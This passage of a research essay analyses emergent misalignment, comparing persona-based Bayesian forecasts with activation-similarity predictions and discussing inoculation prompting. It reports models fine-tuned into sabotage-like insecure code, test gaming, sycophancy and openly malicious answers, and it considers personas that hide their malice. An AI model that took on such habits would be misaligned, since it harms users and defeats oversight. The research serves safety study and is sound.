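It also assumes that the careless engineer makes mistakes at random, whereas a real engineer who never learned about a type of attack will leave the same hole every time. Suppose we add a fourth character, an untrained engineer, with a starting probability of 0.01 taken from the careful professional. Like the malicious engineer, this one writes vulnerable code 60% of the time. The untrained engineer starts out ten times as probable as the malicious one, and vulnerable answers don't change that ratio, so the malicious share can never exceed 1 in 11, or 9%. A forecast of malice therefore depends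 on the training answers containing something that an ignorant but well-meaning author would not have written.

### The dispute over base rates

A reader raised this difficulty in the comments on the persona selection post, arguing that careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones, so insecure code is only slight evidence of malice. If the fine-tuned model had stayed harmless in 99% of its answers, the reader argued, supporters of the persona selection model could have claimed that as a success. The reader even thought that emergent misalignment should count against the persona selection model, because the result would mean that nearly all insecure code comes from malicious people. The reader wanted surprising predictions made in advance rather than explanations of known results.

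A member of the team replied that the training answers don't look like ordinary mistakes, because the vulnerabilities appear for no apparent reason. The reader disagreed, because programmers sometimes get rid of permission errors with chmod 777, a command that lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file, and GitHub contains plenty of old or personal code that nobody meant to be secure. The team member replied that, by their estimate, about a sixth of the answers insert chmod 777 without being asked. In another example, picked at random, an app for remote medical care passes users' insurance data to a Python function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data. The model fills in only a few lines of each program, and those lines always contain a vulnerability.

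The reader and the team member disagreed partly about how much evidence there was. After one example, the table supports the reader, since carelessness is still over 16 times as likely as malice. After six, it supports the team member, if the examples distinguish malicious authors from ignorant ones. The best evidence that they do is probably that no answer is safe, even by accident.

The team member also argued that the fine-tuned model should be compared with the original model. The reply assumed both sides considered malice the likelier explanation of insecure code, which the reader had denied. But the argument requires only that malice be more probable after the insecure code than before. In the table, a single example raises the malicious share from 0.1% to 3%, while carelessness remains the leading explanation. This is a good answer to the claim that emergent misalignment counts against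 the persona selection model. It is a weaker defense of the persona selection model as a forecasting method, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would also satisfy the argument.

The team member denied that a null result would have supported the persona selection model, but also said it would not have been strong evidence against it. This position is consistent if emergent misalignment was improbable on every theory. Suppose the persona selection model gave emergent misalignment a 20% chance and rival theories gave it 2%. Seeing the effect would multiply the odds in favor of the persona selection model by 10. Seeing no effect would multiply them by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, a small drop. On these numbers, the effect strongly supports the persona selection model even though the model gave it only a 20% chance. Low probabilities on every theory also fit the survey in which researchers found the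 real results highly surprising.

The team member and the reader still disagreed about hindsight. The team member said that many observers had doubted the persona view until emergent misalignment changed their minds, so nobody had gone looking for evidence to fit it. The reader answered that the same people would have found support in the opposite result, and that only a view recorded beforehand could show otherwise. But the reader conceded that it was harder to explain away a later finding, in which training on archaic bird names made a model answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

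Supporters of Janus's view did not discover emergent misalignment. One of them admitted this on the same forum, adding that the experiments could have been run at least a year earlier. The same writer pointed to their own older post, which warned that training by reward would bring out manipulative habits that models had absorbed from human text. That prediction was about bad habits that trainers accidentally reward, and it did not extend to training on bad code leading to malicious answers about dinner parties.

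### Why most answers stay harmless

With the invented numbers, six vulnerable answers make malice nearly certain, and 6,000 would make the odds of malice over carelessness a number with 4,667 digits. Yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time on the selected questions and 6% of the time on the pre-registered ones. In the table, the malicious share is 3% after one example and 25% after two. If the malicious engineer's answers were always malicious, even the 20% rate would mean that 6,000 training examples had less effect than two examples have in the table.

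Language models can come closer to the Bayesian pattern when the examples are in the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits a Bayesian model to experiments that use prompts to change a language model's persona in five domains. Adding examples has little effect at first and then changes the behavior suddenly, as in the table, and the fitted model can predict where the change will happen. The puzzle is therefore about fine-tuning and what a malicious author would do outside of programming.

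One possible answer is that the examples show that the vulnerabilities are deliberate but not why. The forum writer who favors Janus's view listed several people who might write such code, including a spy, a disgruntled employee, a teacher's assistant preparing examples for a security course and an internet troll with a programming job. All of them would produce much the same training answers, so training on more answers doesn't help distinguish them, and their relative probabilities stay as they were after pretraining.

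These characters would behave differently from one another outside the training data. If a user said they were bored, the spy would answer helpfully to protect its cover, while the troll would suggest something dangerous. On this account, the misalignment rate reflects the share of characters who are openly malicious. The writer gave the troll a probability of at most about 20%, which is close to the measured rate on the selected questions, but the writer chose that number after the results were public.

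*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers some evidence that fine-tuned models draw on more than one character. It examined versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The original model often notes in its reasoning that it is answering as ChatGPT. After training that rewarded bad answers, the reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, an "edgy persona" or "AntiGPT". Models rewarded for incorrect advice mentioned such personas on many more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice. A model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer, so these mentions suggest what changed but don't prove it.

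The mixture may also depend on the situation. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior everywhere and local personas tied to particular contexts. In their account, the effects of training spread widely when it changes the default persona, but stay mostly within the training context when it changes a local one. They fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviors and 15 training contexts. Behaviors learned in other contexts spread more broadly in models that had first been fine-tuned in the default context, as the proposal implies.

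For insecure code, this suggests that some of the change belongs to a persona that appears only in response to programming requests, which would explain why the effect is weaker elsewhere. It also helps explain why some questions draw more malicious answers than others, but not why the same question sometimes gets a kind answer and sometimes a cruel one.

A third possibility is that the model has settled on a malicious character whose malice seldom shows. Most of what a cruel person says in a day is ordinary. *R²A* (2026), a paper on giving models personas, separates the choice of a persona from the way the model then acts it out. Applied to this puzzle, the distinction gives

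misalignment rate = Σ p(persona | data, question) × p(malicious answer | question, persona)

where Σ means adding up over all the personas. A rate of 20% could come from a character who is always malicious and appears a fifth of the time, or from a character who always appears and is malicious a fifth of the time. Single answers can't distinguish these cases, but long conversations could. Suppose a tester asks ten questions in each conversation. If the model picks a character at the start and keeps to it, as Andreas's network did within an article, about 20% of the conversations will contain malicious answers, and those will be malicious throughout. If one character is malicious in a fifth of its answers at random, about 89% of the conversations will contain at least one malicious answer.

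One weakness of the hidden-malice explanation is that a saboteur who hides vulnerabilities in code has a reason to hide its malice elsewhere too, yet the fine-tuned models openly praised Nazis and called for enslaving humanity. That behavior fits a troll better than a saboteur, but a troll probably wouldn't hold back in 80% or more of its answers, as the models did.

### Gradient descent and Bayes' rule

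Training uses gradient descent, not Bayes' rule, and the two behave differently even in the simplest case. Suppose training can change only the share of each character. The model stores a score for each character and turns the scores into shares with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. For each example, gradient descent changes a character's score in proportion to its share after a Bayesian update on that example minus its share before.

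In the worked example, the first vulnerable answer moves the careless engineer's share from 9.9% to 51% and the malicious engineer's from 0.1% to 3%. Gradient descent therefore raises the careless engineer's score by 0.41 units and the malicious engineer's by only 0.03, so the malicious engineer falls further behind, whereas Bayes' rule would have multiplied the odds of malice over carelessness by six. Gradient descent favors characters who are already probable, and a very improbable one gains slowly at first even if it fits the data best. With enough training the malicious engineer would still become the most probable, because its chance of giving a vulnerable answer, 0.60, is the highest of the three. This would be another way for broad misalignment to appear late in training, after the model has learned the coding task.

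A reader of the persona selection post made a similar point without the mathematics. The reader argued that fine-tuning with suitable settings approximates Bayesian reasoning, but shifts a model more easily toward theories that were already fairly plausible than toward ones that started out very unlikely.

Real training can also change the characters themselves, whereas Bayes' rule as written treats p(y | x, persona) as fixed. The careful professional could learn to write vulnerable code for programming requests and remain careful about everything else. The vulnerable answers would then be less surprising from that character, which leaves less reason to shift probability toward the malicious engineer. Marks and colleagues allow for changes like this. They say that training teaches the model that the Assistant knows the special syntax Claude uses to call software tools, which no character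 in the pretraining text knows.

Fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to represent characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that when models trained on harmful data answered questionnaires in character, they gave more extreme ratings, and their answers varied more when the same character was asked the same question again. Inside one model, Qwen3-235B, the differences between characters lay along fewer dimensions after harmful training than in the original model or in a model trained on benign data. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning only redistributes probability among characters that stay the same. The paper presents the collapse as one aspect of emergent misalignment, so some redistribution may be happening as well. But if a model's version of a malicious engineer becomes cruder during training, what a real malicious engineer would do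 becomes a less reliable guide to the model's behavior.

### Choosing the character before looking at the result

The hindsight objection is much weaker when researchers choose the character themselves. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst took a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and fine-tuned it on safe behavior in only two categories, harassment and illegal activity. They did this separately for several sets of ethical principles. The fine-tuned models were also safer on a general benchmark, including in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

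A general habit of refusing would also produce wider safety, so the researchers looked for further evidence that the models had taken on a character by testing their agreement with different ethical outlooks. A model trained on consequentialist answers, which judge acts by their results, agreed significantly more with consequentialist beliefs than with deontological ones, which judge acts by rules and duties. A general habit of refusing would not produce this difference. A simpler explanation is still possible, since the model may have learned consequentialist arguments from its training answers and recognized similar ones in the test.

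*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studies the separate problem of forecasting how far a trait will spread. It measures a persona as the share of sampled answers that show a trait, such as being unsafe or sycophantic, in the domain of the training data and in other domains. Across several families of models, the rates in different domains often fall along a straight line after a probit transformation. The transformation replaces a percentage with the matching number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

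Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate in an unrelated domain is always three standard deviations lower than in the training domain. A model that shows the trait in 98% of its answers in the training domain would show it in about 16% elsewhere, and a model that shows it in 84% would show it in about 2%. So a trait can be almost universal where the model learned it and uncommon everywhere else, and still fit the pattern. The slope and position of the line come from models already fine-tuned and tested, so a forecaster with only a new dataset and a model that has not been fine-tuned on it would not yet know them.

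## Predicting from similarity to the training data

Similarity-based prediction forecasts how much fine-tuning will change a model's response to a prompt from how similar the model's activations on that prompt are to its activations on the training data. Two prompts with no words in common can be similar by this measure. Anyone with the dataset and the original model can calculate the similarity before fine-tuning, without knowing the training loss or deciding whether a saboteur or a careless engineer wrote the insecure code.

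The earlier illustration gives a reason to expect similarity to the training data to matter. Its coding prompts had activations of 2 on a shared feature and 0.5 on a code-only feature, and training on them raised the harm score by 3.76 on an unrelated question that also had an activation of 2 on the shared feature. Suppose a request to translate a sentence has an activation of only 1 on the shared feature, and 2 on a translation feature that coding prompts lack. Its harm score rises by 1.88, half as much.

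Cosine distance reflects this difference. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The unrelated question is 0.03 from the coding prompts, while the translation request, which changes less, is 0.57 from them.

### Measuring the distance

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real models follow this pattern. It covered 12 combinations of six open models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and four training sets: the insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports.

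For test questions, they sampled 2,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. Many prompts leave no room for a harmful answer, so they told a small Qwen model to be evil and had it answer all 2,000. They kept the 822 prompts whose answers a judge model, GPT-5.4, scored above 50 out of 100 for harm.

They then ran each original model, before harmful fine-tuning, on the training prompts. They recorded its activations in a middle layer at the last token of each prompt, just before the model begins its answer. The average of these activations, called the centroid, represents the whole training set. The forecast for a test prompt is the cosine distance between its activations and the centroid, with a larger distance implying less harm.

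To check the forecasts, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models, had them answer the 822 prompts and scored the answers from 0 to 100 for harm. They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of at most 20 and averaged the scores in each bin. Across the 12 combinations, the Spearman correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so −1 would mean that the score fell with every step away from the centroid. The same models averaged −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the result can't be explained by the prompts near the training data drawing harmful answers from any model.

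### The same content in another format

The three advice datasets are close together in activation space, and the insecure code is far from them. Li and colleagues suspected that this was due to the form of the examples, because a request for advice looks more like a typical test question than a half-finished program does. They rewrote several datasets in a different form with the same content. In the medical data, a question about whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation became a coding task with a field for whether the person had started a new routine. They rewrote the insecure code as advice to programmers.

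On the eight questions from the original study, fine-tuning on code-style data instead of advice-style data with the same content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Similarity to the training data accounts for this, since the eight questions are ordinary chat messages, which look more like requests for advice than like coding tasks.

The two versions did not always have the same content, however. In one published example, the code version contains a faulty check on web addresses. The advice version contains the same check and adds that the fault is fine and fixing it would be fussy. Defending a security hole is stronger evidence of bad character than silently leaving it in, so a character-based forecaster would also expect the advice version to do more damage.

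Another of their datasets is a cleaner test. Its answers express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favorite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence about recorder solos. The misalignment rate fell here too, though it is hard to see why putting the sentence in a function should imply a different author.

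Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers for one combination of topic (medicine, finance or sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarization), then tested them on all twelve combinations. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. Training on harmful medical tutoring should therefore cause more misalignment in sports tutoring than in summaries of medical texts. Someone who predicted the model's behavior by imagining a bad doctor would have expected the opposite, and someone who imagined a person malicious about everything would have had no reason to expect the task to matter.

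### Directions that differ between datasets

Anna Soligo and colleagues had earlier claimed that models misaligned by different datasets develop nearly the same internal misalignment direction, which researchers can add or remove to change how misaligned the models' answers are. Li and colleagues compared the directions from a wider range of datasets using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

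| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Medical advice and odd musical tastes have almost the same direction when both appear as chat, but the directions for the same medical content in two formats are much less similar. The claim of a common direction therefore seems to hold only among chat-style datasets. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which studied a different kind of fine-tuning, also reports low similarity at every layer between misalignment features from different domains.

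Li and colleagues also tested an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

This result comes from one model, and there was no comparison run with a random direction removed. The two directions are almost at right angles, so removing one should have had little effect on whatever the other does. But the rate more than tripled, which suggests that the insecure-code direction also carries something, not yet identified, that restrains the medical model's answers.

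The character view is compatible with different datasets producing different directions, because the datasets can imply different characters, such as a bad doctor and a saboteur. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* found that fine-tuning in different domains produced qualitatively distinct misaligned personas. The comparison between medical advice and its code version is harder to explain on this view, because datasets with nearly the same mistakes should imply a similar author.

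### Comparison with a prompted villain

Li and colleagues argue that it is anthropomorphic to say that emergently misaligned models acquire an evil persona. To support this, they compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with original models that they had prompted to be evil. They either used a system prompt that told the model to act maliciously or gave it harmful answers to the eight original questions as examples to imitate. They used all 2,000 test prompts for this comparison because the 822 used earlier had been chosen with the help of an evil prompt. The table gives the correlation between harm and distance from the insecure code.

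| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | −0.08 |
| Eight harmful examples | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 | +0.43 |

The relationship between harm and distance from the training data is consistent across the fine-tuned models but not across the prompted ones. The average correlation of −0.08 for the evil system prompt comes largely from two strong correlations that cancel out. Under that prompt, harm fell with distance in Olmo about as steeply as it did after fine-tuning, but rose with distance in Gemma.

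There is also little reason to expect the prompted models to become less harmful as questions become less similar to the coding prompts, because neither the instruction to be evil nor the eight harmful examples involve code. A closer comparison would put the insecure code itself in the prompt, so that the prompted and fine-tuned models have the same evidence about the code's author. Under the persona selection model, the two should then behave roughly alike.

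A prompted character may still be a poor stand-in for a trained one, and the evidence is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite research in which the same internal representations of traits such as "evil" accounted for shifts caused by both prompts and training, which would make the comparison fair. But the collapse described in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* would leave a fine-tuned model with a cruder version of the character than a prompted model has.

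The comparison does rule out a model that has become equally malicious on every subject, which is how some popular descriptions of emergent misalignment make it sound. But the persona selection model allows the conversation to change which character the model plays. A question that resembles a coding request could lead the model to play the saboteur more often than one that doesn't, and harmful answers would then become less common as questions became less similar to the training data.

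### How much the distance predicts

Distance may predict the harm on a single prompt much less well than it predicts bin averages, where the correlation is −0.73, because averaging 20 prompts removes most of the variation unrelated to distance. If harm falls linearly with distance and all other variation is independent noise, a correlation of about −0.23 across single prompts would become −0.73 across averages of 20. Distance would then account for about half of the variance between bins but only about 5% of the variance between single prompts.

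Li and colleagues also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, which they could identify only after fine-tuning, so a forecaster working beforehand would have to guess it. Having to guess probably matters less than the averaging, because the correlation was negative across many layers. The measure of distance can matter more. With straight-line distance, the correlation for Gemma trained on insecure code became positive. Gemma's activations at that layer point in almost the same direction for every prompt and differ mainly in length, so straight-line distance mostly measures length.

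For the three advice datasets, a prompt's distance from the training data also partly reflects how much freedom it gives the model. Open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, and a request for life advice leaves more room for malice than a request to translate a sentence. Askin and colleagues likewise found higher misalignment rates on prompts that a judge model had rated as leaving more room for a harmful answer. Li and colleagues found no strong link of this kind for insecure code, so freedom can't explain the result there.

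The harm scores are imprecise. When Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, their scores correlated at 0.60 with the judge's. Random errors would mostly average out within the bins, but a judge that overrated the harm in one type of answer could create or hide a trend.

Zhang and colleagues used the original model's activations on individual test questions to predict the fine-tuned model's harmlessness score on each one. They measured how strongly the activations pointed along 150 random directions, then fitted a regression that predicted the score from these 150 numbers. On questions left out of the fitting, the regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the dataset, the questions and how they summarized the activations. For insecure code, the best version explained 38% and reduced the typical error from 24 points to about 19.

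This is probably better than distance does on single prompts, but the regression learns from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so somebody must already have fine-tuned and tested the model. It also doesn't use the training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the starting model alone determined the scores, different datasets would produce nearly identical patterns across questions, and they don't.

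Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each test question overlapped with the training prompts inside the original model, and how similarly fine-tuning changed the activations on both. The more they overlapped, the more similar the changes were. In a middle layer, at the last token of the prompt, overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the changes were, against 3% for a control that used random directions. In the final layer it explained only 26%. Predicting behavior from similarity to the training data depends on this link between overlap and activation changes, but a similar change in activations does not necessarily produce a harmful answer.

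Distance barely predicts how small changes in wording affect harm. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of the original eight questions by adding random tokens to the end. Harm scores varied widely between versions of the same question, with an average spread of 52 to 74 points depending on the model. In the three models they checked, distance had a correlation of between −0.06 and −0.12 with harm across these versions, and it did no better on some paraphrases. They got correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 on the versions with added tokens by fitting a direction to the fine-tuned model's harm scores on the 822 prompts. Like the regression, this method can be used only after fine-tuning.

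The character view doesn't easily explain this either, since a stray token is not evidence about who is answering. Marks and colleagues discuss a related case, nonsense strings that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. They suggest that the strings exploit faults in the network, so that it still simulates the Assistant, but badly.

### What would separate the two views

Several results fit both views equally well. For example, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A similarity-based forecaster would point out that a fishing trip is closer to the fish recipes than ordinary questions are. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the model learned a "conditional persona", which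 appears only when something in the prompt triggers it. But if a character can depend on context in any way at all, the character view can't predict where misalignment will appear. It needs a rule for which contexts bring out which character, and similarity to the training data is an obvious candidate.

Similarity can also predict the return of habits that have little to do with character, such as writing in capital letters. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested which system prompts brought back an unwanted behavior in models trained with prompts that openly asked for it. Training this way usually keeps the behavior from appearing without such a prompt. For harmful answers, similarity between a prompt's activations and those of the training examples had a correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate in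 one Qwen model and 0.77 in a larger one. For similarity between the texts of the prompts, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. For writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 using activations, and weakly negative using texts. However, the measurements come from models after fine-tuning, and Kwon and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best results.

Askin and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on artificial sequences in which every task had two valid answers, such as the first or the last item in a list. They taught it to give one kind of answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the other kind in a single cell of the grid of tasks. The switch spread to other cells, mostly those with similar tasks. Fine-tuning can therefore cause broad change that follows similarity even in a network that was never trained on human writing. GPT-4o may work differently,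 because it has learned about villains and may use that knowledge.

Another experiment used a misaligned model as the teacher for a student model that began with the same weights the teacher had started from. The teacher stayed the same while the training prompts changed, in one case to math problems. The teacher determined which topics and tasks were most affected, and the prompts affected only how much misalignment the student picked up. If closeness to the student's training prompts decided where misalignment appeared, the math prompts should have shifted it toward math. This counts against using distance from the training prompts as a general rule. It isn't clear evidence for predicting from character, because training the student to match the teacher on almost anything may pull its weights toward the teacher's.

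Distance from the training prompts also can't predict what kind of change will spread, because it doesn't depend on the answers. Each prompt in Askin and colleagues' grid has one aligned and one harmful answer, so both versions of a dataset have the same prompt centroid. Training on the harmful answers made models misaligned, and training a misaligned model on the aligned answers brought the rate of misalignment close to zero. Realignment also spread almost everywhere, whichever task the training data came from, whereas the spread of misalignment had depended on the task.

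A sharper test would keep the prompts fixed and change the author that the answers imply. One copy of a model could be trained on answers by a malicious engineer, and another on answers by a well-meaning engineer who had never learned about security. Prompt similarity gives both copies the same ranking of test questions, from most to least affected. The character view predicts different rankings, in which the malicious copy behaves worst on questions about power and people it could hurt, and the ignorant copy behaves worst on technical questions. Adding a third set of answers to the grid, written by a careless author who means no harm, would allow this test.

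## What happens when the outputs stay the same and the context changes

Researchers have already run the reverse test, keeping the answers fixed and changing the requests. A flawed program reveals much less about the programmer when the user asked for one than when the user asked for a working program. The request should therefore matter a great deal if fine-tuning changes a model according to what the answers reveal about their author, but it should make little difference if only the rewarded answers matter.

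### The educational control

The original group's educational control uses the same insecure answers as the main experiment, but the user asks for insecure code and gives a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The wording of the request and the reason vary across examples. Models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues report the original group's hypothesis that this is because the assistant's behavior can be explained without assuming malicious intentions.

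Someone predicting only from which answers the loss rewards would not have expected this, because the answers are identical and training makes them more likely in both cases. Giordani found that the two datasets do produce different losses in the original model, but using that difference to predict the result requires a more detailed loss-based argument than "the model will learn what the answers show."

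The control also produced a result that the character reading would not have predicted. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the educational models on coding prompts that were not in the training data. The models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the ordinary insecure dataset. An engineer who writes flawed programs for a class should go back to writing sound ones for customers, so a forecaster reasoning from that character would have expected the insecure code to disappear, as the broad misalignment did.

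### Requesting the unwanted behavior

Inoculation prompting turns the educational control into a general method. The trainer adds to the training prompts an instruction that requests or describes an unwanted behavior, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the instruction when the model is deployed. Two groups independently published the idea in October 2025 and adopted a common name for it once they discovered the overlap.

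Tan and colleagues start with a harmless example. They rewrote the answers to short math problems in Spanish and capital letters, then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them three times, each with a different system prompt. The table shows how the three models answered other questions when the system prompt asked only for a helpful, concise assistant.

| System prompt during training | Answers in capitalized English | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
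|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

None of the training answers was in English, yet the model trained with the Spanish instruction usually answered in capitalized English. It had learned to capitalize, which the instruction didn't mention. The method is somewhat fragile, since the 75% fell to 35% when the test prompt no longer asked for concise answers.

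The same group then tried to prevent emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 models trained on the insecure code, on answers that game the way they are evaluated, or on the group's own set of unpopular tastes. Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training substantially lowered the misalignment rate for all three datasets. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. Tan and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 50 for alignment, instead of the usual 30, so their rates are not comparable with the original 20%.

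A model might behave better simply because its prompt in use differs from its prompt in training. To check this, Tan and colleagues compared four prompts on the insecure code. The "malicious, evil" prompt protected the model, and so did one describing a model whose code often contains a subtle error but which is otherwise helpful and honest. A near-copy of the second prompt that left out the errors did not protect the model, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

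In a separate paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four habits that a developer might teach by accident. Their models learned to game the test in programming problems, to agree with a user's mistaken arithmetic, to write toxic replies to Reddit posts, and to give restaurant reviews a high score whenever they mentioned ambiance. In each case, suitable prompts weakened the habit while mostly preserving the skill the data was meant to teach. Instructions unrelated to the habit, such as one forbidding a particular programming language, were much less effective.

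In the programming experiment, requesting the narrow habit weakened it, but models trained on the educational requests still wrote insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that their inoculated models kept writing insecure code because the prompt targeted broad malice. That can't be the whole explanation, because the educational prompts were direct requests for insecure code.

### Two explanations of the same result

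On the character reading, a request explains an answer that would otherwise be evidence of carelessness or malice. The careful professional, the careless engineer and the malicious engineer in the earlier example would all write vulnerable code for a security class, so code written for that purpose doesn't change the probability of any of them. Tan and colleagues similarly describe inoculation as "explaining away" the malign intent that the model would otherwise detect in the data.

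The "malicious, evil" prompt fits this explanation less well. It gives no innocent reason for the vulnerable code, and a decent assistant told to be evil would presumably still refuse to sabotage a customer's program. A forecaster might reasonably have expected that training a model to obey such a prompt would make it worse. The character reading can still explain the result if we assume the model attributes the malice to the instruction rather than to its usual self. But this version is harder to test, because it would fit almost any prompt that turned out to work.

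The loss-based explanation is that an answer is already likely when the prompt requests it, so the model has less to learn. Tan and colleagues propose that making the data less surprising with a prompt reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior in all contexts.

Wichers and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. Suppose that someone can score how strongly a model shows a trait, and that training continues until the model shows it as strongly as the training answers do. Then

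change in ordinary use = k × (level in the training answers − level the prompt already produces)

where k is the part of the change made under the training prompt that carries over when the prompt is gone. With made-up numbers, let the training answers score 80 for a trait that the original model doesn't show at all. If an inoculation prompt already brings the model to 70, training has to add only 10, and with k at 0.9 the trait rises by 9 in ordinary use. Training without the prompt would have raised it by 80.

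They tested whether k is roughly constant by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on answers with chosen traits, such as playfulness and brevity, and scoring eight traits with and without the training prompt. Across 32 measurements, k stayed close to 1 and was a little lower for large changes. As the formula predicts, inoculating against playfulness in answers that were both playful and empathetic also prevented the model from learning empathy, because asking for a playful answer already produces an empathetic one.

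The formula implies that the prompts which best bring out a habit before training should be the best at preventing it afterward. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in the four cases where they could compare the two. This is a useful rule for developers, who can test many prompts cheaply before choosing one. It is also direct evidence for the loss-based explanation, but there are exceptions:

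- Three prompts drew a lot of agreement with mistaken users from the original model, but worked poorly as inoculation.
- One prompt told the model to behave as though the user's solution were right. Replacing the word "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.
- None of the prompts led the base model Qwen 2 to game its tests before training, yet they reduced the habit when used during training. The formula predicts no benefit in that case.

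Wichers and colleagues attribute the last failure to Qwen 2 not having been trained to follow instructions. That would explain why the prompts drew out no gaming answers, but not why they worked. The prompts may have made gaming answers more likely, but not common enough to appear in a sample. The loss on the training answers would be a better test than the sampled rate, because it reflects changes in probability too small to show up in samples.

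The restaurant reviews are the hardest of these cases to describe in terms of character. Scoring reviews by whether they mention ambiance is a bad rule, but it implies nothing about intentions, and the correlation was highest for the reviews. The loss-based formula covers reviews, Spanish and malice in the same way. A character-based forecaster has to treat speaking Spanish and misjudging restaurants as traits of an author, which is possible but adds little to the prediction. Inoculation in general therefore seems explainable without intent, though intent could still matter for insecure code, beyond what the loss explains.

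The loss-based explanation can also account for why the habit of writing insecure code survived. In the earlier illustration of late misalignment, a shift of 8 in log-odds raised vulnerable code to 99.7% and malicious answers to 16%, while a shift of 4 raised them to 85% and 0.4%. If the educational request halved the amount the model had to learn, insecure code would therefore have stayed common while malicious answers nearly vanished. Schreiber and Goldstein got a similar result when they cut the learning rate without changing the prompts.

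### Separating the two explanations

Most inoculation experiments can't distinguish the explanations, because a prompt that makes an answer expected usually also makes it uninformative about which character is answering. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability that the answer to a request will contain a vulnerability. No character can produce one with a probability above 100%, so seeing one can raise a character's share by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

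Much of the loss on a program comes from details like variable names, and a saboteur and a professional would pick a given name about equally often. These details can add a lot of loss without being evidence about the author. So in principle, an experimenter can hold the loss constant and change only what the answer implies about its author.

One test would be to train two copies of a model on the same vulnerable code, with two equally explicit requests. One user wants the code for a security class, and the other plans to use it against their own customers. The experimenter would adjust the wording until the original model gave the code the same probability in both cases, preferably on the vulnerable lines as well as overall. This would take some care, because instruct models often refuse requests like the second one, which makes the code improbable. If misalignment depends on how surprising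 the code is, the copies should end up about equally misaligned. If it depends on the author the code implies, the copy that helped the second user should be worse.

Tan and colleagues showed how much the effect of fine-tuning depends on whether the outputs are already expected under the training prompt. They first trained a Qwen model to answer in German when its system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it on German answers. When the prompt during fine-tuning was "You are a helpful assistant," the model started answering in German as Bob too. When the prompt was "You are Alice.", it kept answering in Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage of training, the "You are Alice." prompt did not prevent the spread. Both explanations predict these results, because German from Alice is unsurprising and is also no evidence about Bob. A second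 version, with capital letters and Spanish, worked as expected for one name and only weakly for the other.

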